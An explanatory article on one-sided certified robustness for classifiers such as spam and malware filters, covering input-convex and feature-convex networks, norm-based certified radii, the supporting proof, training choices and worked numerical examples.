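# Input-convex and feature-convex networks for one-sided certified robustness

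## What is one-sided certified robustness, and when does it fit the attacker?

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or files into malware and clean software. Neural networks classify ordinary inputs well but often misclassify inputs that someone has altered to fool them. Researchers call such an alteration an adversarial perturbation, and it can be too small for a person to notice. In machine learning, work on certified robustness produces certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a given distance of an input changes its predicted class.

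One-sided, or asymmetric, certified robustness requires a proof of robustness for only one class. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate and gains nothing when legitimate mail is flagged, so a filter needs the proof only for the messages it flags. Giving up the proof for the other class allows designs that could not certify both. The main example is a network whose output is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its input, or of a transformed copy of the input. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) stated the general problem and built such networks for it in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. Most of the direct evidence on these certificates comes from their group at the University of California, Berkeley.

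### Failed attacks and proofs

Many defences against adversarial perturbations are supported only by experiments in which the designers attack their own classifier and the attacks fail. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, a plain-language account of the same work, points out that stronger attacks have often defeated such defences later. An attack is a search for a perturbation that fools the classifier, and when one search fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate covers every perturbation up to the stated size, including those no one has thought of trying.

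The exact radius of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Attacks give upper bounds on this radius, and certificates give lower bounds. For example, if an attack changes the prediction with a perturbation of size 5 and a certificate proves a radius of 2, the exact radius is between 2 and 5. A better attack or a tighter proof would narrow that range.

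### How to measure a perturbation

Measuring the size of a perturbation requires a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under different norms, so a certified radius means little unless its norm is known. For example, if every pixel in a 28 × 28 greyscale image (784 numbers) changes by 0.1, the perturbation has l-infinity size 0.1, l2 size 2.8 and l1 size 78.4. If only one pixel changes by 0.1, the size is 0.1 under all three norms.

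Each norm has a dual norm, which measures how much a linear function can change when its input moves by at most one unit in the original norm. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, plus a constant. An attacker with an l1 limit of one does best to change only the input with the largest absolute weight, which shifts the score by 2. With an l-infinity limit of one, the attacker can move all three inputs by one unit each and shift the score by 3.5. With an l2 limit of one, the largest possible shift is about 2.29. So the dual of l1 is l-infinity (the largest absolute weight), the dual of l-infinity is l1 (the sum of the absolute weights), and l2 is its own dual.

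Dividing the score by the dual norm of the weights gives the radius. If the score at some input is 7 and the prediction changes at zero, the attacker needs an l1 change of at least 7/2 = 3.5, an l2 change of at least about 3.06, or an l-infinity change of at least 7/3.5 = 2. These radii are exact for a linear score, while for a convex score, dividing by the norm of the slope at the input gives a lower bound on the radius.

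A general network has no fixed weights to read off in this way, but it may have a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the function can stretch distances in a given norm. If a score has Lipschitz constant 4 in the l2 norm and equals 2 at some input, no perturbation with l2 norm below 0.5 can reduce it to zero.

### The formal problem

Pfrommer and colleagues set the problem up with two classes. Class 1 is the sensitive class, the one whose predictions must withstand attack, such as "malware". A function g assigns every input x, a list of d numbers, a real-valued score. A constant τ (tau), which the user picks, shifts the threshold:

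- f(x) = 1 if g(x) + τ > 0
- f(x) = 2 if g(x) + τ ≤ 0

When τ = 0, class 1 is the set of inputs with a positive score. The classifier is certifiably robust at a class 1 input x with radius r(x) if f(x + δ) = 1 for every perturbation δ whose norm is smaller than r(x). The definition doesn't require robustness for class 2, so an arbitrarily small change may turn a clean file into a flagged one without violating the guarantee.

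The guarantee applies to the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A legitimate email that the filter wrongly flags has a certified radius like any other flagged email. Malware that the filter misses before anyone has altered it has no certified radius. Large radii on detected items are therefore of limited use if the filter detects few items, so a report has to give clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered data) alongside every radius.

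The designer chooses which class is sensitive. For a filter that separates clean binaries from 24 families of malware, Pfrommer and colleagues certified the malware class, which rules out small alterations that would let a detected file through. A second classifier, which needs no certificate, then identifies the family. A two-class guarantee can therefore serve a problem with more than two classes, provided the attacker cares only about the first decision.

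One-sided robustness is asymmetric between classes, but the word "asymmetric" has other meanings in this literature. In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2022) use it to mean that an input may tolerate a larger change in one direction than in another, so the certified region need not be symmetric around the input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses it for random noise whose strength varies across input dimensions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies it to a condition on pairs of nearby inputs where only one input has to be predicted with confidence.

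### Attackers who gain from one error

The idea that some attackers want only one kind of mistake is much older than certified neural networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam, intrusion and fraud detection as games between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains when a malicious item passes and loses when the classifier catches it. It gains nothing from innocent items, whichever label they receive, and it cannot modify them. The one-sided problem keeps both assumptions about what the attacker wants and what it can change.

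Dalvi and colleagues then considered the adversary's best attack. The adversary looks for what they called the minimum cost camouflage, the lowest-cost change to a malicious item that makes the classifier label it innocent, and makes that change only if it costs less than the gain from getting through. In their example, a spammer will not rewrite an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

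Their adversary knew the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and studied an attacker who can only submit items and see which ones the classifier flags. They defined the cost of an altered item x as its weighted l1 distance from the attacker's ideal item xᵃ (for example, the email with the best sales pitch), Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|. The weight aᵢ sets how much changing feature i adds to the cost, and removing the product's name adds more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost among all items that escape detection.

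The minimal adversarial cost connects the older work to certification. If all the weights equal one and the filter flags the ideal email, this cost is the exact l1 radius of that email. A certified l1 radius is then a lower bound on the cost, whether the attacker has full knowledge or has to guess. If the bound is higher than what the attacker stands to gain, an attacker of the kind Dalvi and colleagues described leaves the email unchanged, and the filter catches it.

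Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, considered l1 a natural measure of edits to email, with heavier weights for parts that a spammer can hardly drop, such as the web address the message is meant to deliver. They also proved that when one of the two classes occupies a convex region, an attacker who can only query the filter can evade it with nearly the smallest possible l1 change, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features. Input-convex classifiers have such a region, so their operators cannot rely on attackers failing to find weak spots and need a large enough certified radius.

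Spammers had been making such edits for years. Lowd and Meek used the term "good word attack" for adding words typical of legitimate mail to spam. They found that an attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the currently blocked spam past either of two common statistical filters.

Pfrommer and colleagues add malicious network traffic, fake news, social media bots, hate speech removal and insurance claims to the list of one-sided settings. They also credit earlier defences that exploited the asymmetry in malware detection, using classifiers built so that adding content to a file never helps it evade detection. Those defences cover only additions, whereas the 2023 formulation allows any change to any feature, as long as the changed input stays within a norm ball, the set of all points within a given distance of the original input. Whether norm balls describe real edits to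 malware is a separate question.

### Attackers who want the other error

Some attackers want legitimate items blocked. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) separate integrity attacks, which produce false negatives, from availability attacks, which usually produce false positives. In their example of an availability attack, a merchant wants an intrusion detector to block the sales traffic of a competitor's web shop.

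Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how such an attack can work against SpamBayes, a widely used filter that learns from the mail its users receive. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a client from seeing rival bids can send the client spam that contains the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees. When the filter retrains, it treats those words as signs of spam and sends the real bids to the spam folder. In a test on 20 target emails, with 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A cruder version, in which the attack messages contain an entire dictionary, made the filter useless once the attacker controlled 1% of the training mail.

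One-sided certification fails against this attack for two reasons. The contractor wants a false positive, but the guarantee covers only false negatives. The contractor also corrupts the training data, and a certificate takes the trained classifier as given, so even a two-sided certificate would not have helped. To force a false positive without touching the training data, the contractor would have to alter the rivals' own messages, which Dalvi and colleagues assumed an adversary cannot do. That assumption is usually reasonable for email because people write their own messages. Where an attacker can tamper with other people's items before they reach the classifier, a one-sided guarantee does not cover the false positives this can cause.

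### What the threshold buys

The shift τ is added to every score. As τ rises, flagged items move further from the decision boundary and their radii grow, but more legitimate items cross into class 1 and become false alarms.

In a toy example of this exchange, each input is a single number with score g(x) = |x| − 1. Class 2 items are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and four class 1 items are at 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. For τ between 0 and 1, the boundary is at distance 1 − τ from zero, so a class 1 item at x has an exact radius of |x| − 1 + τ.

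| τ | Class 2 accuracy | Radii of the four class 1 items | Share of class 1 certified at radius 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 75% |
| above 1 | 0% | infinite | 100% |

The bottom row describes a filter that flags everything, so no perturbation can get past it, but the filter is useless. Pfrommer and colleagues note more generally that as τ goes to infinity, the classifier approaches a constant one, with infinite class 1 radii and zero accuracy on class 2. Anyone can report enormous radii this way, so you can't judge a method by its radii without the matching class 2 accuracy.

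To show both, they define a certified-accuracy surface Γ(r, τ), the fraction of class 1 test items that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r when the threshold shift is τ. The last column of the table lists three of its values at r = 1.2. The surface falls as r grows and rises with τ. At r = 0 it equals the clean accuracy on class 1, α₁(τ). The clean accuracy on class 2, α₂(τ), is a separate curve.

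When Pfrommer and colleagues plot the surface, they replace the τ axis with the difference in accuracies, α₁(τ) − α₂(τ), which can be compared across classifiers. Raw values of τ can't be, because they depend on the scale of the score. If every score is multiplied by ten, τ must also be multiplied by ten to have the same effect. They liken the resulting plot to the receiver operating characteristic curve, the standard plot of detections against false alarms as a detector's threshold varies, with the radius as an extra dimension.

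Computing the whole surface takes little computation for a feature-convex network but too much for most other methods, so they compare methods on a single slice, at the shift τ* where α₁ and α₂ are equal. This shift is easy to find because α₁ can only rise with τ and α₂ can only fall. For a classifier that outputs a score, they scan the possible thresholds and keep the one with the smallest gap between the two accuracies. Randomized smoothing, which labels an input by a vote over noisy copies of it, needs more work because the underlying network's threshold affects the vote only indirectly. For this method, they rerun the test-set predictions in a binary search until the two accuracies differ by less than 1%.

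Balancing stops a method from winning by raising false alarms, but it does not reproduce the setting in which a real filter would run. Nelson and colleagues observe that the typical user rarely if ever looks in the spam folder, so a false alarm can mean a lost message. An operator will usually accept more missed spam to avoid that. This requires a lower τ than the balanced one, which makes the radii shorter than the published curves show. The ranking of methods might also change at the lower τ. Designers can also account for the unequal harm of the two errors during training, an approach known as cost-sensitive training.

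### The rival methods

Most certified classifiers protect inputs of every class. Pfrommer and colleagues compare their networks with three families of such methods.

Lipschitz networks get a certified radius by dividing the score by a Lipschitz constant, as described above. In ordinary networks this constant is too large, or too hard to compute, to give a useful radius, so researchers have designed layers that keep it small by construction. Trockman and Kolter did this for the l2 norm with convolutions built from a matrix formula called the Cayley transform. Zhang and colleagues did it for the l-infinity norm with neurons that compute a distance. Each design certifies directly in one norm, and converting the radius to another norm can shrink it greatly. For the 784-pixel image, an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 1/28.

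Bound propagation starts from the set of inputs the attacker could reach and computes upper and lower limits on the network's values layer by layer. If the lower limit on the final score is above zero, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. The limits tend to loosen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a safe input. Programs such as α,β-CROWN, which won the international verification competitions of 2021 and 2022, tighten the limits by splitting the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Each run checks only whether one chosen radius can be certified, so finding the largest provable radius takes repeated runs.

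Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. The larger the majority, the larger the certified radius within which the answer cannot change. Gaussian noise gives a radius in the l2 norm, and other noise distributions give other norms. The method works with any network architecture, but it usually takes thousands of evaluations per input. Because the method estimates the vote from a random sample, the prediction is random and the certificate holds only with high probability.

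## How is a network made convex in its input or in its features?

A function g is convex if, for any two inputs x and y and any θ between 0 and 1,

g(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θg(x) + (1 − θ)g(y)

A function g is convex if g(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θg(x) + (1 − θ)g(y) for all inputs x and y and every θ between 0 and 1. This means the score at any point on the line segment between x and y is no higher than the same weighted average of the scores at x and y. For example, g(x) = x² is 1 at x = 1 and 9 at x = 3. At the midpoint, x = 2, it is 4, which is below the average of 5. If the inequality is reversed, the function is concave. An affine function (a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant) satisfies the inequality with equality, so it is both convex and concave.

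The sublevel set of g at level c contains every input with g(x) ≤ c. If x and y are both in it, the right-hand side above is at most c, so every point between them is also in the set, which makes the set convex. In the one-sided classifier, class 2 is the sublevel set at level −τ. When the score is convex, legitimate mail therefore occupies a convex region, and the filter flags everything outside it.

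The certificate requires the network itself to be convex, not just the region it defines. *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Nesterov, Arend Torres and colleagues, 2022) gives x³ as an example of a quasi-convex function, one whose sublevel sets are all convex even though the function itself may not be. The score x³ + 1 is positive for x above −1. At x = −0.1 the score is 0.999 and the slope is 0.03, so dividing the score by the slope gives a "radius" of about 33, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.9. For a convex score, this division never overstates the distance.

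### Polytopes

One way to get a convex score is to take the largest of several linear scores. *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2014) does this with a classifier that flags an item if at least one of K linear scores is positive. The unflagged items therefore lie where all K scores are zero or below. That region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with at most K faces.

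A boundary with several flat faces is meant to leave wider margins between the classes than a single flat boundary. Positive items often come from different processes and form separate clusters, and a single flat boundary may have to pass very close to some of them. With several faces, each cluster can have its own boundary. For each negative item, training adjusts every face that scores it too high, but for each positive item it adjusts only one face, normally the one that scores it highest. One dataset used to test the method had 1.1 million training examples for detecting malicious web addresses, with more than 2.3 million features.

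Kantchelian and colleagues noticed that the two labels in such a classifier are not interchangeable, because the polytope always encloses the negatives. They offered no certificates. In their experiments, they removed the asymmetry by training a second polytope around the positives and comparing the two scores. The difference between two convex functions is in general neither convex nor concave, so this step discards the convexity that a one-sided certificate needs.

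Other researchers had already trained polytope classifiers, and Nelson and colleagues had named the wider family "convex-inducing" classifiers. *Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes* (2016) describes a related classifier with a smoother, curved boundary that lies within a polytope around the negative examples.

### The input-convex network

The polytope machine has only one layer of linear scores. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2017), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, showed how to keep convexity through many layers. With x for the input and zᵢ for the values in layer i, their network computes:

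- z₁ = σ(C₀x + b₀)
- zᵢ₊₁ = σ(Aᵢzᵢ + Cᵢx + bᵢ) for each later layer

The activation function σ acts on each value separately. It is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The matrices Aᵢ connect one hidden layer to the next, and the "passthrough" matrices Cᵢ connect the input directly to each layer. In a classifier, the last layer is a single unit without ReLU, so the score can fall below zero.

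The score is convex in x if every Aᵢ has only nonnegative entries and σ is convex and nondecreasing.

1. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex. Multiplying the defining inequality by a nonnegative number preserves it, and so does adding several such inequalities together.
2. If h is convex and σ is convex and nondecreasing, then σ(h(x)) is convex. Since h is convex, h(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θh(x) + (1 − θ)h(y). Applying σ to both sides preserves the order because σ is nondecreasing. Since σ is convex, the new right-hand side is at most θσ(h(x)) + (1 − θ)σ(h(y)).

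In the first layer, C₀x + b₀ is affine and therefore convex, so every unit of z₁ is convex in x by rule 2. If every unit of zᵢ is convex in x, then Aᵢzᵢ is convex by rule 1, and adding the affine term Cᵢx + bᵢ keeps it convex. Every unit of zᵢ₊₁ is then convex by rule 2. Repeating this step through the remaining layers shows that the score is convex in x.

The first layer and the passthrough weights may have any sign because they multiply the input itself, and an affine function stays convex when its sign flips. A hidden unit is usually convex but not affine, so multiplying it by a negative weight would give a concave term. For example, ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) is 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2, so it is not convex. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) also drops the requirement that the first activation be nondecreasing, since its argument is affine and convexity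 of the activation is enough.

An ordinary ReLU network can carry an input forward unchanged by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. This requires a negative weight on a hidden unit, which the sign constraint forbids, so Amos and colleagues added passthrough weights, which connect the input directly to later layers. With them, a small network can compute the absolute value as |x| = −x + 2ReLU(x), where the −x comes through a passthrough weight.

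The same two rules settle which standard components a designer can use after the first layer.

| Component | Keeps convexity? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with nonnegative weights | Yes | Each output is a nonnegative weighted sum |
| Residual link (adding a layer's input to its output) | Yes | It adds convex functions with weight 1 |
| Max-pooling | Yes | The maximum of convex functions is convex |
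| BatchNorm with positive scale | Yes | Once trained, it multiplies by a fixed positive number and adds a constant |
| BatchNorm with negative scale | Not in general | It turns convex values into concave ones |
| Sigmoid or tanh activation | Not in general | These functions are nondecreasing but not convex |
| Squaring | Not in general | Squaring the convex function x² − 1 gives a curve with two separate dips |

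Many two-class networks produce one score per class and compare them. If both scores are convex, the decision depends on the difference between two convex functions, which brings back the double polytope problem. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore use a single convex score. For more than two classes, they suggest a convex score for the sensitive class and concave scores for the rest, because a convex function minus a concave one is convex. The certified radius would then be the smallest of the radii computed against each of the other classes.

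### What input-convex networks were for

Amos and colleagues originally designed input-convex networks to make predictions by optimization, not for robustness. Their network scores each candidate answer for a given input, and the prediction is the candidate with the lowest score. If the score is convex in the candidate, every local minimum is a global one, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a worse answer. They used this to assign several labels at once, fill in missing parts of images and choose actions in reinforcement learning. The closest precursor they knew of, a 2009 method by Magnani and Boyd, fits sums of rectified half-planes to data and corresponds roughly to one layer of their network.

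In this setting, the score must be convex in the candidate answer but not in the other input, so Amos and colleagues also designed a partially convex network, which leaves the weights acting on the other input unconstrained. In principle, a filter could use such a network to certify robustness to changes in the features an attacker controls, while letting the score depend on the fixed features in any way. The 2023 classifiers do not use this design.

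Control engineers soon adopted the idea. In *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018) trained convex networks to predict how a physical system responds to a sequence of actions, then searched for the best sequence. Their controller cut energy use in a building's heating and cooling system by up to 20% compared with linear models. Because the prediction at one time step feeds into the next, they made all the weights nonnegative, including those on the input, and recovered the lost flexibility by supplying both u and −u as inputs. *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026) uses a recurrent version without this duplication and again lets the weights acting directly on the input take any sign.

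Another early use was optimal transport, the problem of moving one probability distribution onto another at the lowest cost. When the cost is squared distance, the best map is the gradient of a convex function, and an input-convex network can represent that function.

Optimization remains a major use of input-convex networks. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, embed trained networks in planning problems for food aid, oil well routing and wine blending. Their convex networks matched ordinary ones in accuracy, and the resulting problems were faster to solve. They expect a good fit only where the data suggest a convex or nearly convex relationship, or a concave one if the target's sign is flipped first. In image reconstruction, researchers train convex networks to penalize implausible images, as in *Learning Regularization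 Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025). The certificates in *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) concern whether a minimum is optimal, not robustness to adversaries.

Convexity can also control how a network behaves away from its training data. *Odd-DC* (2025), a work on fast physical simulation, fits an ordinary network and a convex one to samples of x² + y² inside a disk of radius 2. Outside the disk, the ordinary network oscillates, while the convex one continues smoothly upwards. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) also covers two conditions weaker than convexity, semiconvexity and quasiconvexity.

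The robustness certificate relies on another consequence of convexity, that a plane tangent to the graph at one point lies on or below the graph everywhere. Computing the certificate does not require searching for a minimum.

### Convex in the features

A designer can also transform the input before it reaches the convex network. Nesterov and colleagues used a learned, invertible transformation to trace all the inputs that share one output value, such as molecules with the same chemical property. They gave no robustness certificates. Training an ordinary invertible network together with the convex one often led to poor local optima or overly complex transformations, so they switched to a design with added randomness.

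Pfrommer and colleagues instead require the transformation, a feature map φ, to have a finite Lipschitz constant in the chosen norm. Their feature-convex classifier predicts class 1 when g(φ(x)) > 0, where g is convex. If φ leaves the input unchanged, the classifier is input-convex. The Lipschitz constant converts the radius that g gives in feature space into a radius for the original input, which the attacker changes.

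Their map is fixed in advance:

φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|)

Here μ is the average pixel value of each colour channel over the dataset, and the absolute value applies to each coordinate separately. The map doubles the number of inputs to the convex network. They used the map to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their handwritten-digit and malware classifiers reached high accuracy without it.

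Its Lipschitz constants follow from one fact about absolute values. Suppose coordinate i changes by dᵢ in absolute terms. The first copy, xᵢ − μᵢ, also changes by dᵢ. The second copy, |xᵢ − μᵢ|, changes by at most dᵢ, since taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart. This gives:

- **l1:** the total change is at most Σ 2dᵢ, twice the original, so the constant is at most 2.
- **l2:** the change is at most √(Σ 2dᵢ²), so the constant is at most √2.
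- **l-infinity:** the largest change in any feature is at most the largest dᵢ, so the constant is at most 1.

These limits cannot be improved. If a pixel with mean 0.5 moves from 0.8 to 0.9, its features move from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.4), and the l1 change doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If the pixel crosses the mean from 0.4 to 0.6, its features move from (−0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1), and the second feature does not change. Since the certificate divides by the constant, for a given score and slope the map halves the l1 radius, cuts the l2 radius by about 29%, and leaves the l-infinity radius unchanged.

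In return, the score no longer has to be convex in the original input. For example, with a single input x and μ = 0, g can subtract the second feature, |x|, from 1. This g is affine, so it is convex in the features, but the score 1 − |x| peaks at zero and is not convex in x. The classifier assigns inputs between −1 and 1 to class 1, which leaves class 2 as two separate half-lines. Pfrommer and colleagues show a two-dimensional version, in which a ring of points from the other class surrounds a cluster of sensitive points. No input-convex classifier can separate them with the cluster as class 1, but a feature-convex one can.

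An input-convex network can already compute |x| with hidden units, but later layers can only add their outputs with nonnegative weights. Supplying |x| as a feature helps because the first layer can also give it a negative weight. If g never decreases as the absolute-value features grow, the composition stays convex in x.

### Training

The network is convex in its inputs but not in its weights, so training is an ordinary nonconvex problem. Pfrommer and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent with a few additions.

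They keep the weights nonnegative by projection, which means setting any negative weights to zero after updating them. They also keep the BatchNorm scales positive. In their appendix, they describe projecting after each epoch (a full pass through the training data) in one place and after each gradient step in another. Either schedule is valid if training ends with a projection, because the certificate depends only on the final weights. Projection can slow training because it partly undoes the updates. Liu and colleagues found that a moderately higher learning rate often helps, at some risk of instability. Writing each weight as the square or exponential of an unconstrained number makes projection unnecessary.

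Weights that cannot be negative also need a different initialization, because the standard method draws from a distribution with mean zero, which includes negative values. Pfrommer and colleagues draw them uniformly between 0 and 0.003 for fully connected layers and between 0 and 0.005 for convolutions. They describe this as a heuristic that stabilizes training, and later researchers have developed a theory of initialization for these networks.

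The networks for digits and malware have two hidden layers of 200 and 50 units, with passthrough weights. The networks for clothing and for cats and dogs have three and five convolutional layers, respectively, with residual links in place of the passthrough weights. The first convolution is the only one whose weights can be negative, and it has a larger window than the later ones. For cats and dogs, this window covers 11 × 11 pixels, compared with 3 × 3 in later layers.

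The training loss is binary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the network's Jacobian. Binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two classes, is lower when scores are far from zero on the correct side. The Jacobian contains the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. With a single output, it is the gradient, and the penalty is proportional to the gradient's l2 norm. The penalty's multiplier λ ranges from 0.0075 for the cats-and-dogs task to 0.075 for the malware task.

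The penalty enlarges the radii because the gradient's norm is in the denominator of the certificate. Halving the norm at the same score doubles the radius. Shrinking the whole score function leaves the radius unchanged, because the score and the gradient shrink by the same factor. The cross-entropy term discourages this shrinking by rewarding large scores, so training favors functions that reach high scores with small gradients.

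The l2 penalty also limits the dual norms used in the other two certificates. The l1 radius depends on the gradient's l-infinity norm, which is never greater than its l2 norm. The l-infinity radius depends on the gradient's l1 norm, which can be as much as √d times its l2 norm for an input with d numbers, so the penalty constrains that certificate much more weakly.

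## How does convexity yield a certified radius, and how tight is it?

Suppose a feature-convex classifier puts an input x in class 1. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that no perturbation smaller than the following radius can change that prediction:

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖s‖∗)

The numerator is the score. Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map in the chosen norm, and it equals 1 when there is no map. The vector s is a subgradient of g at φ(x), the slope of a plane that touches the graph of g there and never rises above it, and ‖s‖∗ is its dual norm. Where g is smooth, the gradient is the only subgradient.

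A forward pass computes the score and a backward pass computes its gradient. The norm affects only the final division, so the same two passes give the l1, l2 and l-infinity radii.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1

At the input (0.5, 2), the first unit outputs 2.5 and the second outputs 0, so the score is 1.5. Near this input the score equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has slope (1, 1). The dual norms of this slope are 1 for l1 (the largest entry), √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity (the sum of the entries). Dividing the score by these norms gives certified radii of 1.5 in l1, 1.06 in l2 and 0.75 in l-infinity.

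All three certified radii are exact at (0.5, 2), because an attacker can reach class 2 with changes of those sizes. Class 2 is the region where the score is at most zero. Since ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b, this region is defined by x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ 0.5. It is a wedge that opens to the left, with its tip cut off between the corners (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The attacker can reach the first corner by lowering x₂ by 1.5, an l1 change of 1.5. Lowering both inputs by 0.75 reaches (−0.25, 1.25), an l2 change of 1.06 and an l-infinity change of 0.75.

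### The proof

Take any perturbation δ whose norm is below r(x). The proof has four lines:

1. g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + s · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x))
2. ≥ g(φ(x)) − ‖s‖∗ · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖
3. ≥ g(φ(x)) − ‖s‖∗ · Lip(φ) · ‖δ‖
4. > 0

Line 1 says that the graph of g lies on or above its tangent plane. For a smooth g, this follows from the definition of convexity. Write u for φ(x) and v for φ(x + δ), and move a fraction θ of the way from u to v. Convexity gives g(u + θ(v − u)) ≤ (1 − θ)g(u) + θg(v), which rearranges to

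(g(u + θ(v − u)) − g(u)) / θ ≤ g(v) − g(u)

As θ shrinks towards zero, the left side approaches s · (v − u), which gives line 1. Where g is not differentiable, a standard theorem guarantees at least one subgradient, which satisfies line 1 by definition.

Line 2 is Hölder's inequality, which states that a linear function with slope s changes by at most ‖s‖∗ times the length of the step. Line 3 bounds the length of the step in feature space by the Lipschitz constant times the length of the step in the original input, which the attacker controls. Line 4 follows because ‖δ‖ is smaller than r(x). At a distance of exactly r(x) the bound is zero, and a score of zero belongs to class 2, so the guarantee holds only for distances strictly less than r(x).

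The theorem requires s to be nonzero. If s were zero, the tangent plane would be flat, so the score could never fall below its current positive value and the classifier would put every input in class 1. So for any classifier that uses both labels, the formula never divides by zero.

The proof requires only that g is convex and φ is Lipschitz, so it also covers the single-polytope classifier of Kantchelian and colleagues, where the radius is the largest linear score divided by the dual norm of that score's weights. The proof also holds for any norm. For example, in the weighted l1 cost of Lowd and Meek, changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ, and the dual norm of s is the largest |sᵢ|/aᵢ. With a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, the dual norm of (1, 1) is 1/2, and the certified cost at (0.5, 2) is 3. The certificate is tight at this point because the minimum-cost evasion lowers x₁ by 1.5, which also costs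 3.

A threshold shift τ adds a constant to the score without changing the slope, so the radius becomes (g(φ(x)) + τ) / (Lip(φ) · ‖s‖∗). Once the score and slope of every test item are known, simple arithmetic gives the certified accuracy at every radius and threshold, so computing the whole surface Γ takes little computation for these networks.

In high dimensions, the three radii can differ greatly. For an image with 784 pixels, a score of 1 and a slope whose entries are all 0.01, the radii are 100 in l1, 3.57 in l2 and 0.13 in l-infinity. Pfrommer and colleagues observe that as images grow, a classifier naturally depends less on any one pixel. This shrinks the largest entry of the slope and lengthens the l1 radius, while the sum of the entries, which sets the l-infinity radius, grows with the number of pixels. A short l-infinity radius can still be tight. If the score in this example is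 linear, all three radii are exact, and an attacker can reach the boundary by changing every pixel by about 0.13.

### Creases

At (2, 2), the argument of the second unit is zero, so the graph of g has a crease there. The score is 3. If we treat the second unit as off, the slope is (1, 1) and the l2 radius is 3/√2 = 2.12. If we treat it as on, the slope is (2, 0) and the l2 radius is 1.5. Both slopes are subgradients, as is every mixture (1 + t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1, so both radii are correct lower bounds. The larger one is exact.

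The certificate needs a subgradient, and automatic differentiation returns one even at a crease. This follows from *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks*, which describes every subgradient of an input-convex network by working backwards from the output. A ReLU unit passes back all of the weight it receives if its argument is positive, none if it is negative, and any fraction if it is zero. Each choice of fractions gives a valid subgradient. Automatic differentiation makes one such choice when it fixes the slope of ReLU at zero to a number between 0 and 1.

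Ordinary networks lack this protection. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 returns a slope of 0 at x = 0.

Real inputs rarely land exactly on a crease, but they can land close to one, and the certified radius jumps from one side to the other. Moving from (1.99, 2) to (2.01, 2) lowers the certified l2 radius from 2.11 to 1.51, even though the exact radius rises slightly, from 2.11 to 2.13. Two nearly identical pieces of malware can therefore receive quite different certificates when they are almost equally hard to disguise.

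### Where the bound is loose

At (3, 2), both units are on, the score is 5 and the slope is (2, 0). The slope's dual norm is 2 for each of l1, l2 and l-infinity, so the certified radius is 5/2 = 2.5 in all three. The exact radii are 4 in l1, 2.92 in l2 and 2.5 in l-infinity.

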